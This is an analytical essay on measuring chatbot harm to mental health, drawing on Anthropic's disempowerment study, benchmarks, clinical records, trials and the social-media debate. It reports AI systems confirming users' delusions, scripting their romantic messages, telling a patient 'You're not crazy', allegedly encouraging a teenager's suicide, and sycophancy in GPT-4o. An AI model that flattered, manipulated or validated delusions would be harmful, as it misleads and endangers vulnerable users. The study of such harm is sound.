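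On the same day, Common Sense Media reported on tests with more than ten accounts posing as teenagers. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted the parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active. OpenAI could settle the argument by publishing how long alerts take to reach parents in actual use.

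### Conversations that could mislead the user

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a slower kind of harm. The researchers call a person "disempowered" by a conversation if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They took 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

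Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people that family members or intelligence agencies really were persecuting them, with replies like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote a user's messages to a romantic interest word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

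All of these are encounters. Sharma and colleagues chose the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do afterwards. In conversations where the potential was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that it had become real, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations.

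These figures give a rough rate of harm among conversations with the potential for it. Anthropic's chart shows moderate potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 245 conversations, and adding the severe cases brings the total to about 0.5%. Roughly one in ten of those conversations therefore showed signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief. The same calculation for actions gives about one in fifty.

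Sharma and colleagues think their counts of realised cases are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't go back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the counts could also be too high, since a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true. The ratings are also less exact than they sound. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" from the model counts as agreement with a human's "moderate". For beliefs, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model mistook one in ten moderate cases for severe, the severe share would be inflated by about half.

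The definition is also broad. Its severe level covers both an AI that confirms a delusion and one that "provides fabricated information", so inventing a book title could in principle get the same rating as confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

The overall share also depends on what else people use Claude for. Software development accounts for about 40% of conversations and hardly ever raises the problem, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. If the number of programmers using Claude doubled, the overall share would fall even if conversations about relationships were no safer. Reporting the share for each topic separately avoids this distortion.

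Anthropic reports that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but doesn't know why. Because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, it had to measure the trend in conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have submitted fewer complaints about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

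Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when they appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgements and regretted it, but people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it remained pleased. The EU Kids Online question about being "bothered" would miss such cases too, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. This also weakens an earlier Anthropic finding that people who came to Claude for counselling, company or advice typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns, but someone would also sound more positive after Claude confirmed their belief in a divine mission.

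### Test scores and real conversations

Companies publish test scores far more often than they publish shares of real conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer invented conversations the figure was 86%. When the model continued real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly, it was 91%, though Anthropic warns that this test doesn't measure how Claude would do from the start of a conversation. The failure rate therefore ranges from 1.4% to 14%, depending on the test.

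OpenAI similarly warns that failure rates on its own test don't represent real conversations, because it chose examples that were likely to go wrong. Its new model passed 91% of the time. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. For real conversations, OpenAI published only a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies since August 2025, without the starting rate.

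In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) combine test scores with data on what people ask. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are dangerous. They took the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, from a published test, and the frequency of dangerous requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula.

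| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Requests of this kind answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

Categories with similar refusal rates get results that differ by a factor of 800. Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from their own inputs, and the two rows appear to have been swapped. The formula also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test requests, and that every answer is bad. Sexual content ranks first because people ask for it so often, although one answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand erotic stories.

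A better method is to examine real conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with 20,000 sessions on Ash. In a test on suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the prompts, and to 10% when the testers added "This is for a presentation". In the real sessions, the team looked for people at risk whom Ash hadn't directed to crisis help. Their screening model flagged 800 sessions, of which a separate safety system had already caught 456. Clinicians read the rest and found 80 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of those, Ash had pointed the user to crisis help.

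The three failures are 0.015% of all the sessions, 0.38% of the flagged ones (the figure in the study's abstract), or 3.75% of the 80 that the safety system had missed. The most relevant rate for a person in danger is how often Ash fails in real cases, which is at least 0.56% because at most 536 of the flagged sessions were real. This is still low, though most of the study's writers work for Slingshot AI. The study records whether Ash offered a helpline number but not what users did after closing the app.

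### Four million poor replies

Mengesha and colleagues wanted a national total rather than one company's share. They propose that every such count start by specifying the population, the opportunity for harm, the event to count, and the period. For chatbots and self-harm, this means counting the conversations between Americans and chatbots in a calendar year in which a user seeks support and gets a bad reply.

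They then grade the evidence for both the harm and the amount of use in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, provides the number directly.
2. The analyst builds an estimate from several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to estimate, for example because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

The conclusion gets the weaker of the two grades, and for chatbots and self-harm both grades were second tier. The team estimated weekly chatbot users in the United States for each month by taking ChatGPT's weekly users, keeping the 18% who live in the country, and scaling up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation a week, then added up the months to get 4 million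 conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The full-year share of inadequate replies fell from 60% to 33%, while their number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their yearly totals don't show changes within 2025. Applying their method to single months gives roughly 130,000 poor replies in January 2024, about 600,000 in July 2025, and 130,000 again in December 2025, when seven times as many people were using chatbots as in January 2024. The team describes this as a period of rising harm, but on its own assumptions the monthly number had returned to its starting level by the end.

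Some of the assumptions are shaky. The 60%, 20% and 8% come from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the true shares in ordinary use, and therefore the totals, are probably much lower. The trend holds only if the gap between hard and ordinary conversations stayed the same. The 0.15% dates from October 2025, but the team applies it to January 2024. It covers signs of suicidal planning, while the question also includes self-harm without any wish to die. The team also treats Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with the user and are popular with teenagers, as if it behaved like ChatGPT. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists differ over what counts as a poor reply.

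Mengesha and colleagues drew many random combinations of inputs, allowing the harm estimates to be off by a factor of two either way and the estimates of use by a factor of 1.5. Use rose while the harm rate fell in 58.6% of the combinations, both rose in 9.8%, and the trend was too unclear to classify in 31.6%. These percentages account for errors in the size of the inputs, but not for the chance that a test of hard cases is the wrong input.

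The team also used the AI Incident Database to set a lower bound for the estimate. A language model read the entries and estimated how many people each one affected. The totals were 2 victims in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The number of matching entries rose only from 2 to 12, and six of the 12 were about individual people. Two others accounted for nearly all of the increase in victims. One was an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harm, and the other was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

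A company's estimate of how many distressed people use its product entered an incident database, and a program counted those people as victims. The resulting lower bound can't independently check the estimate, because both draw on OpenAI's announcement. It also isn't a lower bound on poor replies, because the announcement concerned what users wrote.

The 4 million figure counts poor replies rather than injuries, and many of the people who received one will have called a friend afterwards. Just under 50,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, so even if all of them had received a poor reply, there would be about 80 poor replies for each death. The estimate does not cover smaller injuries, such as a night of worse despair, or the people whom a good reply helped.

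### Bad experiences on Instagram

Social media companies faced the same difficulty earlier, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used two measures. Its public reports give one called *prevalence*, a term epidemiologists use differently. Reviewers label a random sample of views, and Meta uses it to estimate the share of all views that were of content that breaks its rules. In the third quarter of 2021, 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment.

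In the same year Meta asked about 238,000 Instagram users what had happened to them in the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described the results in an October 2021 letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He made the letter public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee two years later. About half of the users (51%) said they had had a bad or harmful experience on Instagram that week. Among those aged 13 to 15, about one in eight had received unwanted sexual advances. Only 1% of those with a bad experience had reported it, and Meta took the content down in 2% of the reported cases.

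Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between 0.05% and 51%. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week. If 0.05% of views are of bullying, that person will see an average of 0.7 bullying posts a week. If those posts are spread at random, about half of such users will see at least one. Meta could therefore truthfully report that one view in 2,000 is of bullying while half of its users see bullying every week. The share of views is useful for judging how well the company enforces its rules, but a parent wants to know how likely their child is to see bullying.

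The rest of the gap comes from what each measure counts. Meta's figure includes only posts that break a rule, and much of what hurts teenagers doesn't break one. A classmate's "nice shirt" can be cruel in a way no reviewer could recognise. Sexual advances often arrive in private messages, which a sample of views of posts will mostly miss. The survey used the broad phrase "bad or harmful" and covered only seven days, and both tend to raise the count. The 51% therefore measures unpleasant encounters and is probably somewhat too high, while the 0.05% measures broken rules.

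Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied in 2023 that the two figures measure different things and that the company acts on both. They do measure different things. But Meta published its prevalence figures every quarter, while the public learned of the survey only because Béjar released his letter, so for two years outsiders could see only the smaller number.

The percentages AI companies report resemble Meta's prevalence measure. OpenAI counts replies that don't fully comply with its own description of desired behaviour, but a reply that complies can still hurt somebody. To match the Instagram survey, companies would ask a random sample of chatbot users the "bothered" question each week. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor replacement because Anthropic's users liked the conversations that misled them.

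### What only the company can see

Some facts about chatbots exist only in company records. The company can see a whole conversation, including hundreds of earlier messages that a user may leave out when describing the last one. It can see that someone returned every night for a month, or that poor replies became more common on the day a new model was released. It can also count the conversations in which nothing went wrong, which newspapers don't report. Outside researchers can check very little of this without the company's permission.

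A company knows less about its users than about their conversations. An account may belong to a 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth, or be shared by three people in one household. Someone who discusses the same worry with ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI looks like a light user to each company. Anthropic assessed conversations one at a time, so a belief that grew over 40 short chats might have looked mild in each one.

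A company's usage data don't show what happens after a conversation ends unless the user comes back and describes it. If a man writes about suicide and then stops using the chatbot, the company's record is the same whether he recovered, switched to a competitor or died.

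## Clinical records, experiments and studies over time

Psychiatrists, courts and researchers who follow people for weeks can find out what happened to users after they talked to a chatbot, and some can test whether the chatbot contributed.

### Cases from clinics and courts

A 19-year-old man came to a clinic for first-episode psychosis (a first loss of contact with reality) believing that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report that six weeks of antipsychotic medication helped only a little. His parents noticed he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His delusions began before those evenings, so the chatbot probably didn't start them. It may have kept them going, or he may have turned from people to the chatbot because he was getting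 worse.

A case that Joseph Pierre and colleagues published in 2025 comes closer to showing a cause. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat log, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her "You're not crazy". She recovered in hospital on medication and relapsed three months later, after returning to long sessions with chatbots. In drug safety, a symptom that returns when the patient takes the drug again is strong evidence that the drug caused it. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a prescribed stimulant, so the relapse has at least three possible causes.

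Doctors usually find a mixture of causes in these cases. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Because of such doubts about the chatbot's role, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis". It also notes that these patients mostly have delusions, without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often come with psychosis.

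A good case report can still establish a mechanism. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them, and doctors have since found chat logs in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion. His *Chatbots and delusions* proposes other mechanisms for mania, including lost sleep and flattery that lifts an already elated mood. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that such evidence can generate hypotheses about mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis. The evidence is enough reason, though, for a company to change how its chatbot answers and for a psychiatrist to ask patients which chatbots they use.

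Published cases of psychosis among chatbot users can't show how often chatbots cause it, because nobody knows how many similar users had no trouble or would have fallen ill anyway. In countries where researchers have measured it, very roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred published cases are therefore compatible with chatbots causing many cases of psychosis or almost none.

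Larger collections of cases still don't show how common harm is among chatbot users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental-health harm that people submitted through a survey. The researchers found delusions in 102 of them (55%), most often involving a belief that the AI was conscious, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the belief. The 55% applies only to people who answered a survey about harm, not to chatbot users in general. Within the group, about a third reported earlier mental illness and only 6% earlier psychosis, so either chatbots can affect people without a known illness or many respondents left out their history. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experiences.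 Most of these experiences were bad, but the collection has the same gap because it leaves out patients whose chatbot use never came up.

Lawsuits produce documents that researchers rarely get, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal messages. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself, alleges that a Character.AI chatbot formed an obsessive relationship with him and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* Futurism interviewed a man who claims in a lawsuit that ChatGPT led him into psychosis. A complaint gives only one side's account, and a verdict would decide responsibility in only one case. Families also seldom sue unless they have found the conversations.

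The same caution applies to reports of benefit. Scientific American also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of Replika users felt it had directly helped them avoid suicide. Those users can't know what they would have done without it, just as Setzer's mother can't know what her son would have done.

### The notes of 54,000 Danish patients

Østergaard, of Aarhus University, wanted researchers to begin with case reports, according to the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. His group then searched the records of the psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the service treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and that the researchers searched more than ten million staff notes about them for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings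 such as "ChatGBT". They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read each note for signs that chatbot use had contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, which affected 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

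The readers could identify only potential harm because they couldn't see the conversations. They had a clinician's summary, usually a sentence or two about something the patient had mentioned. The six cases on suicide and self-harm include patients who asked a chatbot about methods. These patients were already in danger, and the chatbot may have refused to answer. There was also no comparison group, and Østergaard's group acknowledges that some of the 38 would have got worse without a chatbot.

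The true number of cases is almost certainly much higher than 38. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes cover only patients who brought the subject up. UMass Chan Medical School cites a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody. The search terms would also miss patients who mentioned only Replika or Gemini by name. The 126 patients are 0.23% of the 54,000 treated. If a tenth of all those treated used a chatbot at some point, the notes mention about one user in 43.

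Staff recorded a harm in the notes of 38 of the 54,000 patients, or 0.07%, but that share depends mostly on what staff wrote down, so the rate of harm remains unknown. The number of such notes rose over the period, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He still expects that "far more" cases went undetected and advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His advice is reasonable, because a doctor doesn't need to know the rate before warning a patient whose delusions a chatbot might confirm.

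### A larger search in Tennessee

In October 2026 a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published a search of four times as many patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the notes by hand. This left 73 patients, whom they divided into three groups:

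- 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, which the team called "AI psychosis";
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use;
- 17 whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking for recipes.

The second group shows why somebody has to read the notes. A patient who believes that an AI is controlling the television has a delusion with a modern subject, much as earlier patients had delusions about radio waves. A keyword search would have counted that patient as harmed by a chatbot. The raters agreed on 86% of classifications, and a third person decided the rest.

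The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total. Bergson and colleagues write that this agrees with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the agreement means little because one figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of messages. The patient total also includes people treated for depression, anxiety or anything else, although only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases. As a share of those patients, the figure would be many times higher.

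The Danish figure of 7 per 10,000 patients covers every kind of harm. The 11 Danish cases of worsened delusions come to 2 per 10,000, close to the American figure of 1.3 from Vanderbilt. Both numbers may be too low because clinicians in both places wrote about chatbots only when the subject came up.

Bergson and colleagues also found that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had apparently brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. The team suggests that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. That would fit the cases, since people whose beliefs are still forming may be easier to persuade. Another possible explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history at a first episode and so are more likely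 to hear about a chatbot.

The timing of the cases suggests that GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with its users, may have contributed. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released it in May 2024, a span that covers about 57% of the study period. But ChatGPT use and press coverage of chatbot delusions also grew enormously in those months, and the team says that its design can't separate these possible causes.

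### Giving people a chatbot, or taking it away

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the groups should otherwise be alike at the start, including in how lonely or ill they are. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the best-known example, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or any they liked). OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the teams registered their questions in advance, recruited people online and paid them $100.

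People in all the groups ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Differences between the groups were small. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own subject, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice groups did slightly better than the text group after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But the expressive voice made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so this adjustment may remove part of its effect.

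The most alarming result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so the randomisation can't show that longer use caused these differences. The team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, which would produce the same pattern.

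Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of Llama, Meta's open model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to eager for friendship. Their study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people who had talked to the friendly versions had almost exactly the same emotional health as those who had talked to the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (SD, the usual unit for the spread of scores between people), with a margin of 0.05 either way.

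The average concealed that, over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early sign of dependency. It was somewhat more common with a friendly version of the chatbot, with about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The team calls 23 and 11 the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but being sad to say goodbye isn't yet a harm. Nobody knows what share of these people would go on to neglect their friends or sleep.

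Three other trials compared chatbots with something else to do:

- In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups.
- SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 first-year students. Those who texted a fellow student they had never met became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.
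- Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, gave some of 977 students a support program based on conversational AI for 12 weeks. Their anxiety fell more than that of students in group therapy or on a waiting list, and the benefit was still there three months later.

The last result concerns a program designed to help people with their mental health, so it doesn't show that a general chatbot or a virtual girlfriend would have the same effect.

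*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, published in November 2026) reports a trial with 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. This means that a randomly chosen person from that group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. The group's general emotional state didn't change.

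This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use slightly increases loneliness, but participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. Two weeks after the trial the gap had grown to 0.16 SD, but by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group had dropped out, so the remaining participants may no longer have been comparable.

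The trials conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different changes. Using an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day is a small addition to a person's life, while giving up AI for two weeks interrupts habits formed over months or years. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference.

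### What an average can hide

None of these trials could have detected the severe harm in the case reports. If the friendly chatbots in the British trial had worsened the mental health of one person in 100 by 3 SD, enough to take somebody of average mental health below 99.8% of the population, and everyone else had stayed the same, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.03 SD. That is well inside the trial's margin of error, so the published result would still have been "no discernible effect", even though harm that severe and common would be a public-health disaster. Benefits to some people could also cancel out harm to others in the average.

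Counting severe cases directly would take far more people. If 25 in 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, about two in 100,000 do so in a given month. Roughly 800 people in the British trial talked to a friendly version. Even if those versions had multiplied the risk of psychosis by 100, the trial would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no cases. To detect a doubling of the risk, researchers would need more than a million people in each group for a month.

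Studying volunteers is also a poor way to find rare harm. Researchers have a duty to protect participants, so they monitor them and step in when someone is in danger. The people in the case reports lacked this protection. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and a person in love with a chatbot would presumably refuse. Trial participants and the people in case reports differ even more in how much they use chatbots. The average participant in the MIT trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the whole month, while Petrova mentions a man who talked to a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day. In the collection of 185 reports, half of the people who said how long they had used chatbots had done so for a year or more.

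Trials can still help if they measure a more common problem that comes before the severe harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, and lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as possible earlier signs. A trial with 2,000 people can show whether a chatbot makes them sleep less. Researchers would then have to find out separately how many people who sleep badly because of a chatbot become seriously ill.

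### Distressed people look for chatbots

Surveys reach thousands of people who use chatbots in their own way, including some who would never join a trial. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes findings from the JED Foundation, an American mental-health charity, on 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when they were in emotional distress were more likely to have poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, cautions that AI use may contribute to the distress, or students already in distress may be more likely to turn to AI.

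The second explanation is more plausible from the start, because a child who is never distressed can't use AI when in distress. Some of the suicide attempts may also have happened before the child had used a chatbot. An invented school of 1,000 pupils shows how large a gap differences in distress alone can produce. In this school, 200 pupils are often distressed, and 15% of them have suicidal thoughts, compared with 2% of the other 800. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, but 40% of the distressed pupils and 10% of the rest turn to one when they are upset.

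| | Turn to a chatbot when upset | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Often distressed | 80 | 120 |
| Rarely distressed | 80 | 720 |
| Have suicidal thoughts | 14 (8.5%) | 32 (3.9%) |

Even if a chatbot had no effect on pupils, those who turn to it could be more than twice as likely as other pupils to have suicidal thoughts, because they were more distressed to begin with. Comparing only pupils with similar levels of earlier distress would remove the gap. But a single survey measures only current distress, and the researcher can't rule out that the chatbot has already changed it.

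The wider literature has the same weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles on chatbots built on large language models, reports that "problematic use" correlates with mental-health symptoms. But problematic use is defined by signs such as dependency and withdrawal, which overlap with those symptoms, so some correlation is expected even if neither causes the other. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as population-level effects.

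Following the same people over time is better, because researchers can see whether the chatbot use or the harm came first. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article for the app company Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used chatbots more for company were lonelier later, and lonelier people later used them more. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data on young people also suggest a link in both directions. Such a loop is plausible, and it would mean that a single survey overstates the harm from chatbots, even when there is some. But the order of events doesn't prove cause. A teenager whose parents are separating may start talking to a chatbot in March and become depressed in June because of the separation.

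### The quarrel over teenagers and social media

Psychologists have argued about these problems in social media research for almost a decade, with far more data. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, published an analysis of two American surveys and one British survey, covering 355,358 teenagers in total. They worried that a researcher could get almost any answer from such data by choosing which questions counted as "well-being", which counted as "technology use" and what else to adjust for. In the British survey alone, they counted more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices.

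Their method, called specification curve analysis, replaces the choice with a procedure:

1. List every reasonable way to measure the cause and the effect, and every reasonable set of adjustments.
2. Run all the resulting analyses, or a large random sample if there are too many.
3. Line up the results by size and look at the whole range, particularly the middle.

Orben and Przybylski found that teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the same surveys, eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. Newspapers picked up the potato comparison, which made fear of screens look silly.

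Jonathan Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that the comparison with potatoes resulted from the analysts' choices. In 2022, they and two colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on the same three surveys, but separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. They also stopped adjusting for things that social media might have changed, such as how a teenager gets on with parents, because adjusting for a consequence removes part of the effect. (Adjusting for time in the MIT trial raises the same problem.) Among girls, the correlations between social media use and poor mental health then ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, larger than those for binge drinking or hard drugs in the same data.

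Twenge and Haidt also argued that "variation explained" makes serious risks look trivial. Suppose a quarter of girls are heavy users and 10% of them are depressed, compared with 5% of the others. Heavy use then explains less than 1% of the variation in depression, although heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. If the link were causal, heavy use would account for a fifth of all the cases. Their arithmetic is right, but neither side's correlations can show whether heavy use causes depression, and depression may well lead girls to spend more time on their phones.

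Studies over time have produced evidence for both sides of the debate. Orben, Przybylski and the psychologist Tobias Dienlin followed 12,672 British teenagers and compared each one with their own average. They found tiny effects in both directions, with more social media use predicting lower life satisfaction and lower life satisfaction predicting more social media use. In 2022 Orben's group found that the effect depended on age. More social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15, but not in most other years of adolescence. Analyzing all teenagers together had averaged these ages with the rest.

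Experiments didn't end the argument. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 SD, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed short experiments with long ones. In experiments lasting a day or a few days, they argued, people may miss their phones, while those lasting several weeks tend to show a benefit. In one of the largest of the longer experiments, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks, and the users' well-being rose by about 0.09 SD. Zhao and colleagues modelled their AI trial on this kind of experiment and found an effect on loneliness of almost the same size.

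The dispute was still open in 2026. In January, University of Manchester researchers who had followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years reported no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. Haidt and Rausch maintain that the harm is large enough to have raised national rates of mental illness. Both sides now largely accept that the average association is small and that some teenagers fare much worse than others. They disagree about how many do, and about whether a small average effect on nearly everybody amounts to an epidemic.

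The most useful lesson for chatbot research is to choose subgroups before collecting data. Fang and colleagues tested many traits and found that people who became attached easily or avoided their emotions ended the month lonelier. They rightly call these results exploratory, because if twenty traits have no real effect, one on average will still look significant at the usual threshold. The ages that Orben's group identified also need to be checked in new data. Researchers who suspect that chatbots harm people in the early phase of psychosis, as the Vanderbilt records suggest, should name that group in advance and recruit enough of its members.

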